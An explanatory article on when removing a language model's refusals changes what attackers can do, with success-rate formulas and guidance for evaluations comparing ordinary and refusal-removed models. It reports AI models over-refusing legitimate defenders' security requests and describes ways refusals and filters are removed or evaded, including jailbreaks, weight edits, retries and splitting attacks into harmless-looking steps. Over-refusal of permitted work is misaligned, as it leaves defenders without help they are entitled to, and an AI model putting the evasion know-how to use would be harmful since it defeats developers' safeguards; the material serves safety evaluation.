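# Capability-bound and willingness-bound misuse: when removing a model's refusals changes what an attacker can do

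## What can stop a model from helping with an attack

An attacker can ask a large language model for help with attacking a computer system or deceiving people for gain. The model may refuse, or it may try and do the work badly. Misuse is willingness-bound when refusal is the main obstacle, and capability-bound when the main obstacle is the model's lack of skill. The difference matters for safety because people have found many ways to stop a model from refusing, but these help an attacker only with work the model could already do.

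A model that refuses to help and a model that lacks the skill can look alike from outside. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked models of one family to rewrite safe programs to contain a known type of security flaw. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts and that determine what a model does), declined every request. A model with 3 billion parameters rarely declined, but on the longer programs in the test it produced the flaw only 32 per cent of the time. The large model was much more skilled, since it succeeded on 88 per cent of the same requests after the researchers removed its refusals. A table of successes alone could easily make it seem less skilled, because the table would show 0 per cent for the large model and 32 per cent for the small one.

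Published scores have the same ambiguity. Cybench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) of professional-level security exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI systems on offensive and defensive security work, counts refused runs as failures in the Cybench score and reports the refusal rate separately. Without that rate, a reader can't tell how many of the failures were refusals. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks and risk frameworks mainly concern proficiency, and offers a method for measuring refusals as well. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) adds that an answer may also fail because outside software cut it short or because the test is faulty.

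### The two bounds

A task is capability-bound for a given model if the model mostly fails at it even when it tries, and willingness-bound if the model could mostly do it but declines. Removing refusals therefore changes little for capability-bound tasks and a lot for willingness-bound ones. Refusal removal means any change to a model, its input or its safeguards that makes the model attempt requests it would have declined. The share of all requests that succeed is S = w × c, where w is the share the model really attempts and c is the share of those attempts that succeed.

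A model may refuse a request that it couldn't have carried out correctly anyway. Removing the refusal then gives the attacker only a broken program, so the task counts as capability-bound. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes capability as the upper limit of the threat, and the model's willingness to cooperate matters within that limit.

Whether misuse is capability-bound or willingness-bound depends on the combination of model, task, user and budget. The 7-billion-parameter model that Carleo and colleagues tested refused 73 per cent of requests about longer programs but only about 5 per cent of those about short ones, although the researchers asked for the same flaw in both cases. The user matters because an expert can recognise and repair a nearly correct answer, while a beginner is left with code that does not run. Budget matters because it limits the number of attempts.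 A model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty is little help to someone who gets a single try, but someone who can make a hundred independent tries and easily check the results will almost certainly get at least one success.

For the same reason, a finding that a model cannot do something depends on how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. This effort is usually called elicitation, and it consists of the prompting, tools, time or extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. A claim such as "writing exploits is capability-bound" is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the tools, the user and the budget, and it can go out of date with the next model.

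### Trained refusals, filters and restricted access

A commercial model may not help with an attack because the model refuses, because software around it blocks the help, or because the developer's terms of access don't allow it.

A trained refusal comes from the model itself. Developers first train a model on a broad mass of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller and more specific material. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, they usually teach refusals by showing the model examples of requests and suitable refusals, and by rewarding it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Forum says the main weakness of these methods is that they change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place. The 14-billion-parameter model above fits that description, because it could write the flawed code all along but had been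 trained not to.

A deployment filter is separate software, often a second and smaller model, that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them without changing the main model's weights. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes running into one while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He received an error message instead of an answer. The message cited Anthropic's usage policy and linked to a form for requesting an adjustment. A user can't tell from such a message whether the model would have refused the request or whether it could have done the work.

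Refusal statistics do not always separate a model's own refusals from a content filter's blocks. *Beyond Success Rate* counts a failed Cybench run as refused if the model's last turn matches typical phrases of apology, inability or policy, or if the provider's records show that a content filter intervened. A single refusal rate can therefore combine the two, although they call for different remedies. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* distinguishes help that a model "would have refused" from help that its safeguards "would have blocked".

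A filter that checks one request at a time can also miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many requests and alerts the customer's security team. The article mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others.

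A developer can restrict access by account, reserving a model, or a looser set of filters, for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers of access for security work: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Free accounts are not eligible, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies after approval. Helton applied to the programme, and Anthropic approved him for "dual-use" security work within days. An earlier Anthropic page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, lists requests that stayed blocked for everyone who applied through the ordinary form, including ransomware development and mass data theft.

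Developers combine these layers because any one can fail, and they change which ones they rely on most over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying heavily on isolation and monitoring while a model is in training, then relying more on the model's own behaviour and on system-level controls as access widens.

A developer can also try to keep the skill out of the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developer excluded attack code and malware source from the training data, and separately trained the model to refuse. The exclusion is meant to lower c, and the refusal training lowers w. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a user can put missing knowledge back by including it in the request or fine-tuning the model, and that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material.

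### Removing a safeguard on closed and open-weight models

Someone can get around a trained refusal by rewording or reframing the request until the model complies, which is usually called a jailbreak, or by changing the model through further training or weight edits. Isaac and Gervais insist that these are different interventions and may expose different capabilities, so a result from one does not carry over to the other. A user can also get a request past a deployment filter, or run the model somewhere without it. Where access is restricted, a user can gain it by getting the developer's approval or by obtaining someone else's approved account.

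What an attacker can change depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers or a cloud partner's, and users send requests over the internet. An outsider can usually change only the input. If the developer also sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can change the model too, but the developer can screen them and their data. The developer can also watch for misuse, fix a filter overnight and close accounts.

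An open-weight model's developer has published its parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and modify it. Of the three safeguards, only the trained refusal comes with the weights, and anyone with a copy can edit it. They can also run the model without a filter, and they have no account to close. Carleo and colleagues had to use open-weight models because their method of removing refusals needs direct access to the weights. For an attacker with a copy and the means to modify it, the only remaining limit on the model's help is what the model can do.

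Even when a model is closed, other people can copy some of its skill without its safeguards. OpenAI warns of people who collect a closed model's answers without permission and train a second model on them.

### Limits outside the model

Even a capable and willing model may not be enough for an attack to succeed. The attacker needs some skill to direct the model and judge its output, and many attacks also require money, materials, an account on the right system or a receptive audience. The target's defenses can also stop an attack. A working exploit fails if the machine's owner has already fixed the flaw, and so does a persuasive email if the recipient checks with a colleague before paying.

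*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an attacker's position using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the expertise, infrastructure, materials, access and staff the actor already has. A model can add rungs, but actors start at different heights, so the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state programme. Uplift is what a person achieves with the model beyond what the same person achieves without it.

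Biology is the clearest example because so much of the work is physical. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that access to a model had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. The two results are compatible because someone with a good written plan still has to handle the materials. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and its result does not rule out a small effect.

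Fewer of these outside limits apply in computer security. The work is entirely digital, and a model with access to the right tools can carry out steps that would otherwise require a skilled person. An attack that was limited by the user last year may therefore be limited by the model now.

### Offensive tasks and the means of testing them

An offensive task is any work that could serve an attack. Writing a deceptive email is among the easiest and takes ordinary writing skill. Finding out which software a target runs, writing malicious code, and moving from one compromised machine to the next are harder. Among the hardest is writing a working exploit, a program that uses a specific flaw in software to do something the software's owner never allowed. A model can be very poor at writing exploits even if it writes deceptive emails fluently.

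Defenders do much of the same work as attackers. Companies send their own staff deceptive emails as training, and penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weak points before attackers do. Anthropic says this overlap, which the field calls dual use, is why cybersecurity is so hard to safeguard. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studies how refusals harm defenders, using 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams protected live systems against professional attackers. All the students' requests were legitimate, so every refusal in that set was a mistake.

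The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it would help an attacker or a defender. Security practitioners who assembled test requests for *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) found pairs that looked almost the same but plausibly deserved different answers. Some differed only in the preamble or the computer environment. Developers who make different choices about what to refuse will produce models that attempt the same task at different rates, even if the models are equally skilled.

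Many tests of offensive skill are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. Producing the flag proves that the break-in worked. The developer of Beam used 50 such challenges from Irregular, a security-evaluation company, and judged the model's offensive skill "competent but clearly bounded". The format appeals largely because it is simple to score, but the exercises have known solutions and no one defending the system, so they only approximate a real attack.

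Such exercises often test an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. An agent may work for many steps before it refuses one. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the run ends at the first refusal the software detects, and the scorer marks whatever the agent has produced by then.

Developers find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse by testing a helpful-only model, an internal version that follows instructions and hasn't been trained to refuse. Ordinary models often refuse questions about dangerous capabilities, as *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* points out, so testing only those models would understate the danger. Anthropic (2026) describes tests on several helpful-only versions and the final release candidate in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the model. OpenAI also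 ran the internal cybersecurity tests in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets a standard for testing a model without its refusals. The tested version should refuse nothing, and on uncontroversial subjects it should be at least about as capable as the released model. Developers may have to build this version for the test, because if they trained the model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, no earlier version without refusals exists.

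## How the bottleneck determines the effect of removing refusals

Overall success is S = w × c, where w is the attempt rate and c is the success rate of those attempts. Removing refusals raises w but not c, and it can lower c if the change damages the model, so S can rise or fall.

### The gain and the break-even point

Let w′ and c′ be the two values after removal. The gain is w′c′ − wc, which can also be written as

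gain = (w′ − w) × c + w′ × (c′ − c)

Here (w′ − w) × c is what the extra attempts would add at the model's old success rate, and w′ × (c′ − c) is the loss from any damage to its skill. If the removal eliminates every refusal without damaging the model's skill, w′ is 1 and c′ equals c. The total gain is then (1 − w) × c, the refusal rate multiplied by the success rate, which is large only when the model refuses often and would usually have succeeded.

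The invented figures below assume that after removal the model attempts every request.

| Task | w | c | c′ | Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive email | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9% | 90% | +81 |
| Working exploit | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 2% | +1.8 |
| Report on a target's software | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 38% | 36% | −2 |

The success rate rises tenfold for both the email and the exploit. If the removal eliminates all refusals without reducing the model's capability, this factor is 1/w, so it depends only on how often the model refused before. The gain in percentage points also depends on c, and is 45 times larger for the email than for the exploit.

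The share of failures that are refusals does not reveal the bottleneck either. Out of 1,000 requests for an exploit, the model in the table refuses 900, attempts 100 and succeeds twice. The task is capability-bound, even though refusals make up 90 per cent of the failures. Removing them turns only 18 of the 900 refused requests into successes, because the model succeeds at 2 per cent of the requests it attempts.

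A gain of under two percentage points can still matter to someone who makes many attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. By this method, 100,000 exploit requests would yield 2,000 successes instead of 200. The tenfold increase is the relevant figure for an attacker who makes that many requests, but for an attacker with only one try, the relevant figure is the difference in percentage points.

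Removing refusals helps the attacker only if w′c′ is greater than wc. When removal is complete, the proportional fall in c must be smaller than the original refusal rate, so even a small loss of capability can outweigh the gain if the model rarely refused. For the report on a target's software, the model originally refused 5 per cent of requests but lost 10 per cent of its skill (from 0.40 to 0.36), so the attacker ended up worse off. For the email, the model could lose almost 90 per cent of its skill before the attacker was worse off.

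The experiment by Carleo and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula. On the longer programs, their 7-billion-parameter model attempted about 27 per cent of requests, and about 81 per cent of those attempts produced the flaw. Removing every refusal without reducing the model's capability should therefore have raised overall success to 81 per cent, but the measured figure was 90 per cent. The estimate of 81 per cent rests on only about 16 attempts, so one or two more successes would have closed the gap. The 3-billion-parameter model had refused none of these requests, so the formula predicts no gain. Its success rate fell from 32 to 25 per cent, a change within the variation between runs. The formula gives no prediction for the 14-billion-parameter model, which refused every request and so left no attempts from which to estimate c.

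### Tasks in several stages

Many attacks succeed only if all of their stages succeed. Anterola and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the probabilities that each stage succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Suppose that a model with no refusals left succeeds at four stages with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. It completes the whole task about 3.6 per cent of the time. Perfecting the three strong stages would raise that only to 5 per cent, while improving the weak one from 0.05 to 0.5 would raise it to about 36 per cent. The weakest stage limits the overall success rate, and removing refusals does not make the model better at that stage.

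Refusals also accumulate over stages. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step can make an agent's whole task fail. If a model refuses each step 10 per cent of the time, and its refusals are independent, it gets through ten steps without a refusal only about 35 per cent of the time. A refusal rate that looks minor on single questions can therefore be the main obstacle in a long task. If the model is skilled at all ten steps, removing its refusals nearly triples its success rate. In the four-stage task above, by contrast, removing the same rate of refusals raises success only from 2.4 to 3.6 per cent.

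The pass rates of safeguards that act one after another multiply in the same way, because an attempt happens only if the deployment filter lets the request through and the model then agrees to it. Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents 61 legitimate biology tasks adapted from published research. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40 per cent of the runs and the model refused another 4 per cent. Removing only the model's trained refusals would raise the attempt rate from 56 to at most 60 per cent.

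When an attacker has alternative routes, the strongest one matters most. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of getting into a network as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the chance of getting in by a deceptive email and q the chance of getting in through a software flaw. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, the attacker gets in 62 per cent of the time. The model's weakness at exploits hardly protects this target, because the attacker can use the email instead.

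Multiplying the success rates of an attack's stages can mislead when testers measure each stage separately. For example, a three-stage attack might face two equally common kinds of target, with each stage succeeding 90 per cent of the time against poorly defended targets and 10 per cent against well-defended ones. The average for each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent for the whole attack. The true figure is about 36.5 per cent, because an attacker who gets past the first stage has probably met a poorly defended target and is therefore likely to pass the remaining stages. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this correlation between stages.

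Treating each stage as either a success or a failure also loses information. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes this assumption and notes that partial successes and failures can affect later stages, for example by making it harder to evade the target's defenses. The calculation can also leave out improvements. If a model of the attack already gives reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) a 100 per cent chance of success, better reconnaissance can appear only as a higher chance of success at a later stage.

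### Repeated attempts

If each try at a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the deceptive email, p is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 before removal, so at least one of twenty tries succeeds about 85 per cent of the time. This assumes that refusals are independent from one try to the next. If the model always refuses the same 90 per cent of requests, retrying helps only with the other 10 per cent, and the overall success rate stays near 10 per cent however often the attacker tries.

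After refusals are completely removed, an attacker who tries twenty times almost always succeeds, whether the original refusals were random or fixed. Removal therefore raises a persistent attacker's success rate by only about 15 percentage points if refusals were random, but by about 90 if they were fixed.

Real refusals seem to lie between these extremes but are closer to fixed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, varying the randomness of the answers. Across the models, only 18 to 28 per cent of the requests got answers in more than one category of refusal, partial answer or full compliance. The models refused 79 to 93 per cent of the time, so most of the stable decisions were refusals. Stability also varied by subject. On the Llama model, 89 per cent of the requests about copyright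 had fewer than 16 of their 20 answers in agreement, compared with 22 per cent of those about hacking.

Such a pattern makes retries less useful. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model always refuses 80 per cent of requests and attempts the rest half the time, again with c = 0.9. The average attempt rate is still 0.1 and a single try succeeds 9 per cent of the time, but the chance of at least one success in twenty tries is only about 20 per cent. However, Larsen repeated each request in identical words, and a person who rewords a request may well get a different decision.

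Retries can also make up for a lack of skill. In the exploit case, a single try after removal succeeds 2 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty independent tries succeeds is about 33 per cent, up from about 4 per cent before removal. The calculation fails if the model lacks knowledge the exploit needs, because every try will then fail for the same reason.

With repeated attempts, the average success rate over many requests rises more slowly than the success rate on a single request would suggest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and repeated attempts to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On any single item, doubling the number of tries squares the remaining chance of failure, so a 10 per cent chance becomes 1 per cent. Averaged over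 all items, each doubling usually removed only a roughly constant fraction of the remaining failures, because a few items had a tiny chance of success on each try. One Llama model was an exception because repeated attempts eventually succeeded on every harmful request, so no such items held its average down.

Each round of failures also changes the mix of unsolved requests. According to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), after n rounds the weight of problems with success chance p among those still unsolved shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)^n. If half the requests have a 50 per cent chance of success at each try and half have a 1 per cent chance, then after five rounds about 97 per cent of the unsolved requests are those with a 1 per cent chance. The first-round success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a sixth try will work.

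### When refused requests differ from accepted ones

The arithmetic so far assumes a model would do as well on the requests it refuses as on those it accepts. Let a be its success rate on accepted requests and r the rate it would reach on refused ones. Success before removal is w × a. If removal is complete and doesn't reduce the model's capability, success rises to w × a + (1 − w) × r. The gain, (1 − w) × r, depends on r rather than a, and nobody can observe r while the model is still refusing.

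This selection problem can greatly change the forecast. In the email case, a is 0.9. If r is also 0.9, removing refusals raises the success rate to 90 per cent, but if the refused requests are harder and r is only 0.3, the rate rises only to 36 per cent.

Models tend to refuse harder questions when the subject is harmless. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) let models answer or decline factual questions, then asked the declined questions again with instructions that required an answer. They used both passes to estimate the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The averages for five models ranged from 0.24 to 0.56 across four sets of questions, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. A model's accuracy on the questions of this kind that it accepts therefore overstates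 how accurate it would be on those it refuses.

However, those models declined because they did not know the answer, while safety refusals depend on how harmful a request appears. Wintermute and colleagues found that systems that often refused legitimate biology tasks also often refused tasks with a concealed hazard (correlation 0.91), which they attribute to the surface wording of the requests. If wording drives refusals, difficulty may have little to do with them, and *a* would be a fair estimate of *r*. But alarming wording can also be correlated with difficulty, because a request for a complete attack is likely to sound worse and be harder than a request for one small part of it.

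The programs used by Carleo and colleagues show how the mix of requests a model accepts can distort its measured success rate. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused mostly long programs, so about nine-tenths of its attempts across the two sets were on short ones. Pooling the sets did not skew the result, because after removal the model succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on both. With its refusals removed, the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 48 per cent of short programs and 25 per cent of long ones. If a model with those success rates had refused mostly long programs, its results on accepted requests would have greatly overstated its ability across both sets.

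Both w and c can also change when the model's underlying skill stays the same. When Pan and colleagues instructed models to be more cautious, the models answered fewer questions and got a larger share of those answers right. A cautious model can therefore have a higher c than an equally knowledgeable but less cautious one, because it skips more of the questions it would have got wrong. Comparing c between two models is safest on requests that both attempted.

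Testing models on harmless questions instead of dangerous ones avoids most refusals but introduces a similar uncertainty. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimate dangerous capability by multiplying accuracy on harmless questions by compliance with dangerous requests. They warn that this estimate will be too high if models are less capable of answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

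### How tasks move as models improve

A task can become willingness-bound even if models refuse it just as often. Suppose that successive models all attempt 10 per cent of requests for a working exploit, while c, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises from 0.02 to 0.3 and then to 0.9. The share of requests that succeed rises from 0.2 to 3 to 9 per cent with refusals in place, and from 2 to 30 to 90 per cent with refusals removed. A test that records only refusals would give the same result for all three models, although removing refusals adds 81 percentage points to an attacker's success rate with the latest model, 45 times the 1.8 points it adds with the first.

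If refusals become stricter as skill grows, the success rate of unmodified models can stay the same. A model with willingness w = 0.1 and capability c = 0.09 succeeds 0.9 per cent of the time, and so does a later one with w = 0.01 and c = 0.9. Removing refusals completely raises the earlier model's success rate to 9 per cent and the later one's to 90 per cent.

Dombrowski and colleagues observed much the same pattern across models of different sizes. In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest. Most of the unmodified models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, so their estimated dangerous capability stayed low and roughly flat as size increased. With safeguards removed, compliance reached as much as 95 per cent and estimated dangerous capability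 rose with size. Multiple-choice accuracy is only a proxy, since a model that picks the right option may still be unable to carry out the work. Even so, tests of the unmodified models alone would have missed most of the increase in estimated capability.

An attacker who gets a refusal can also fall back on their own skill, which the formula so far leaves out. Let b be the attacker's chance of success alone and h the chance with the model's help. If the attacker works alone whenever the model refuses, removing refusals completely adds (1 − w) × (h − b) to their chance of success, because refusals withheld only the model's uplift, h − b.

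*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates for one such step, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware against a large company. Security experts estimated the group's chance of success once it had access to the model's capabilities, but not its chance of getting that access. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without a model at 25 per cent. The experts put it at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the Cybench benchmark.

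If the model refuses 90 per cent of the time, these figures imply that removing refusals would add 4.5 to 9 percentage points with the models of early 2025, and 13.5 to 36 with the stronger model. The estimates are rough, because only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. Producing the malware is also only one step of the attack. The group must first get in with a deceptive email, and afterwards move through the company's network and steal data or money. Doubling the chance of producing working malware doubles the group's overall chance of success only if the odds at the other steps stay the same.

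## Designing an evaluation that separates refusal from lack of skill

Testers can find out whether refusal or lack of skill is the main obstacle by running the same offensive tasks on the ordinary model and on a version with its refusals removed, then comparing the results task by task. The comparison shows how often the model succeeds at tasks it used to refuse. It works only if testers can recognise a real success and the two runs differ only in the model's willingness.

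### A test of success

Testers should judge an answer by whether it accomplishes the task, not by how cooperative it sounds. If the task is to write a program, they can run it in an isolated system and check what it does. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of the stages of a penetration test, counts programs that run without a syntax error separately from those that achieve the intended effect, because a program can run and still accomplish nothing.

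Written answers are harder to grade, and early research on jailbreaks often graded them badly. Many papers counted a jailbreak as successful if the model did not explicitly refuse, and claimed success rates near 100 per cent. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43 per cent against GPT-4, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024).

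The study then compared automatic graders with human judgement. Five people rated how far each jailbreak had succeeded in 1,361 answers from four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that only searched for typical refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher than the human raters did, on average. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so a researcher using it would often have preferred the less useful ones.

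The StrongREJECT grader gives a refusal 0 and scores any other answer by averaging how specific and how convincing it is, so it measures both willingness and skill. On average, its scores were only 0.01 higher than the human ratings, and the difference was about as small for HarmBench, a grader other researchers released at about the same time. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so Souly and colleagues chose questions that have checkable answers and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. That makes the grading more reliable, but questions this easy barely test a model's most advanced skills.

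Testers also need to know that each task has a solution, because an impossible task looks like a capability-bound one. Yang and colleagues carried out every attack in their test systems themselves before giving the tasks to models.

### Recording the outcome of each run

Testers should record each run as blocked by a filter, refused, partly answered, attempted and failed, or succeeded. Only the last two count as attempts when testers calculate w and c. Testers usually need the provider's records or the error message to tell a filter's block from the model's refusal.

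Evaluators also have to check the whole run for refusals. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) checked every message in *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, because agents sometimes refused only after using several tools.

The hardest runs to classify are those in which the model does a different task without saying so. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked for a tweet encouraging self-harm, might write one discouraging it. The model did not explicitly refuse, but its failure had nothing to do with skill. Such runs belong under "partly answered", along with answers that leave out the dangerous part. Isaac and Gervais judge separately whether the model refused and whether it made a substantive attempt, and in ambiguous cases they record the disagreement instead of choosing a single label.

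Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out about 16 per cent of the tasks for Google's Gemini models because of an interface error. Testers should report such runs separately, and if they drop a task from one side of the comparison, they should drop it from the other too.

### Running the same tasks without refusals

A helpful-only model is usually the best choice for the second run because the testers can give it the same requests. Approved access also allows the same requests, but it may lift only the deployment filter and leave the trained refusals in place. If the testers remove both the filter and the refusals at once, the comparison measures their combined effect, and the testers can tell which one was stopping the model only from the outcome records of the ordinary run.

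Outside researchers often have neither option. They can modify an open-weight model or use a jailbreak, but a jailbreak changes the request, which may itself make the answer worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same jailbreak text for all their models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it cut refusals from 85 to 17 per cent and raised the average score on harmful tasks from 13.5 to 68.7 per cent. Because the model still refused 17 per cent of requests, testers have to measure the refusal rate again after trying to remove refusals, rather than assume it is zero.

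The testers should choose the tasks before they know which ones the model refuses, and use the same version of the model throughout. A developer may update a hosted model without notice, so alternating between the two conditions is safer than running them weeks apart.

### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

Harmless tasks show what the model can do when it has no reason to refuse. Each of AgentHarm's 110 basic tasks has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. In one harmful task, the agent must find someone who makes fake passports and order one by email, and in the harmless version, it must find a consulate's website and report a lost passport by email. Both require searching, reading a page and writing to the right address.

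If the harmful and harmless tasks match well, a model's score on the harmless ones predicts how well it will do on the harmful ones once it stops refusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82 per cent on the harmless tasks it attempted. When jailbroken, it attempted about 83 per cent of the harmful tasks, so its predicted score on them is 0.83 × 0.82, or about 68 per cent. Its measured score was 68.7 per cent. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 78 per cent, but its measured score was 72.7 per cent. The jailbreak may have reduced GPT-4o's skill, or its harmful tasks may have been somewhat harder than the harmless ones.

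These scores come from easy tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues used simulated tools that return prepared answers, and they say that being able to complete their tasks is not in itself a dangerous ability. A score of 82 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the agent could carry out a real fraud four times out of five.

Matching harmless tasks to harmful ones is difficult in computer security because the field's ordinary vocabulary triggers refusals. In the student competition that *Defensive Refusal Bias* examines, models refused 30.5 per cent of legitimate requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of similar requests without them. A model may still refuse a harmless task that keeps these words, but removing them may make the task easier. Testers can check the match by giving both sets of tasks to a model that refuses neither. If it does much better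 on the harmless tasks, they are too easy to serve as a comparison.

With multiple-choice questions, testers can sometimes get an answer even when the model would refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to starting its reply with each of the letters A to D, and count the most probable letter as its answer. This works only if testers can see those probabilities.

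### Sham modifications and general ability

Any change to a model can alter its results, even if the change has nothing to do with refusals. An evaluation can control for this the way medical trials do, with a sham treatment. Here the sham is a modification of the same kind and size that is not expected to remove refusals. If the real method edits the model's internal activity in a direction linked to refusal, the sham can edit it in a random direction. If the real method is further training, the sham can be further training on ordinary harmless material.

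Isaac and Gervais use both kinds of sham. In their tests, a random edit reduced refusals of security tasks from 17 to 11 per cent, the same fall as the targeted edit produced. Without the random edit for comparison, a researcher would have credited the whole fall to the targeted edit.

Testers should also run the unmodified model twice, because models often answer the same request differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, in which any difference between two samples from one model must be noise. If 4 tasks in 100 switch between success and failure across two runs of the unmodified model, then 4 switches after a modification are not evidence that the modification had an effect.

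A test of general ability shows whether removing the refusals damaged the model. Dombrowski and colleagues have another model grade the quality of answers to harmless requests before and after the removal. Isaac and Gervais include 20 general tasks in their set of 60.

Souly and colleagues measured how 37 jailbreaks affected models' skill. They used the jailbreaks to ask forbidden questions of a model that already answered such questions, and harmless exam questions of GPT-4o. Neither model had much reason to refuse, so any fall in its score had to come from the jailbreak's effect on its ability. The jailbreaks that did most to stop other models refusing tended to lower both scores.

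### Equal tools, time and tries

Both runs need the same tools, time limit and number of tries. A refusal may take seconds while an attempt takes an hour, but testers should not use the time saved for extra tries at other tasks.

Extra tries can greatly raise a model's score. When Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the best of five tries under the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 65 to 80 per cent and Mistral Large 2's from 67 to 91. Some of Claude's gain may have come from tries on which it didn't refuse. Mistral had refused nothing under the same jailbreak in the main test, so most of its gain probably came from better attempts.

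Instructions can also affect the two runs differently. A prompt asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to alternate between reasoning and action raised the model's refusal rate from 85 to 93 per cent without the jailbreak, but lowered it from 17 to 13 per cent with the jailbreak. Testers who used this prompt in only one run would have confused its effect with that of removing refusals.

Unequal limits can also make one model or system look less skilled than another. Yang and colleagues capped answers from Claude 3.7 at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), while most of the other models could write as much as their developers allowed. A cap can cut off a long program, which the scorer records as a lack of skill. In their tests of whole attacks, one automated system could issue up to 100 commands in the exploitation phase, while another had five interactions for each of its three roles. Differences in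 their results therefore reflect these limits as well as the systems' abilities.

### Hints at each stage

When a model tries and fails, testers can find the weak stage by giving it the correct result of one stage after another. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 tasks without help, 23 when testers tell it which software the target runs, 27 when they also name the flaw, and 75 when they add a plan of attack. The jump from 27 to 75 shows that the model's main weakness is planning, and that it can usually carry out a plan it is given.

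Yang and colleagues use a version of this design. When they test a single stage, they give the model the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake can't lower a later score. However, a model that does well when starting from the experts' answers may do worse when it has to build on its own flawed work, so tests of the whole task are still necessary.

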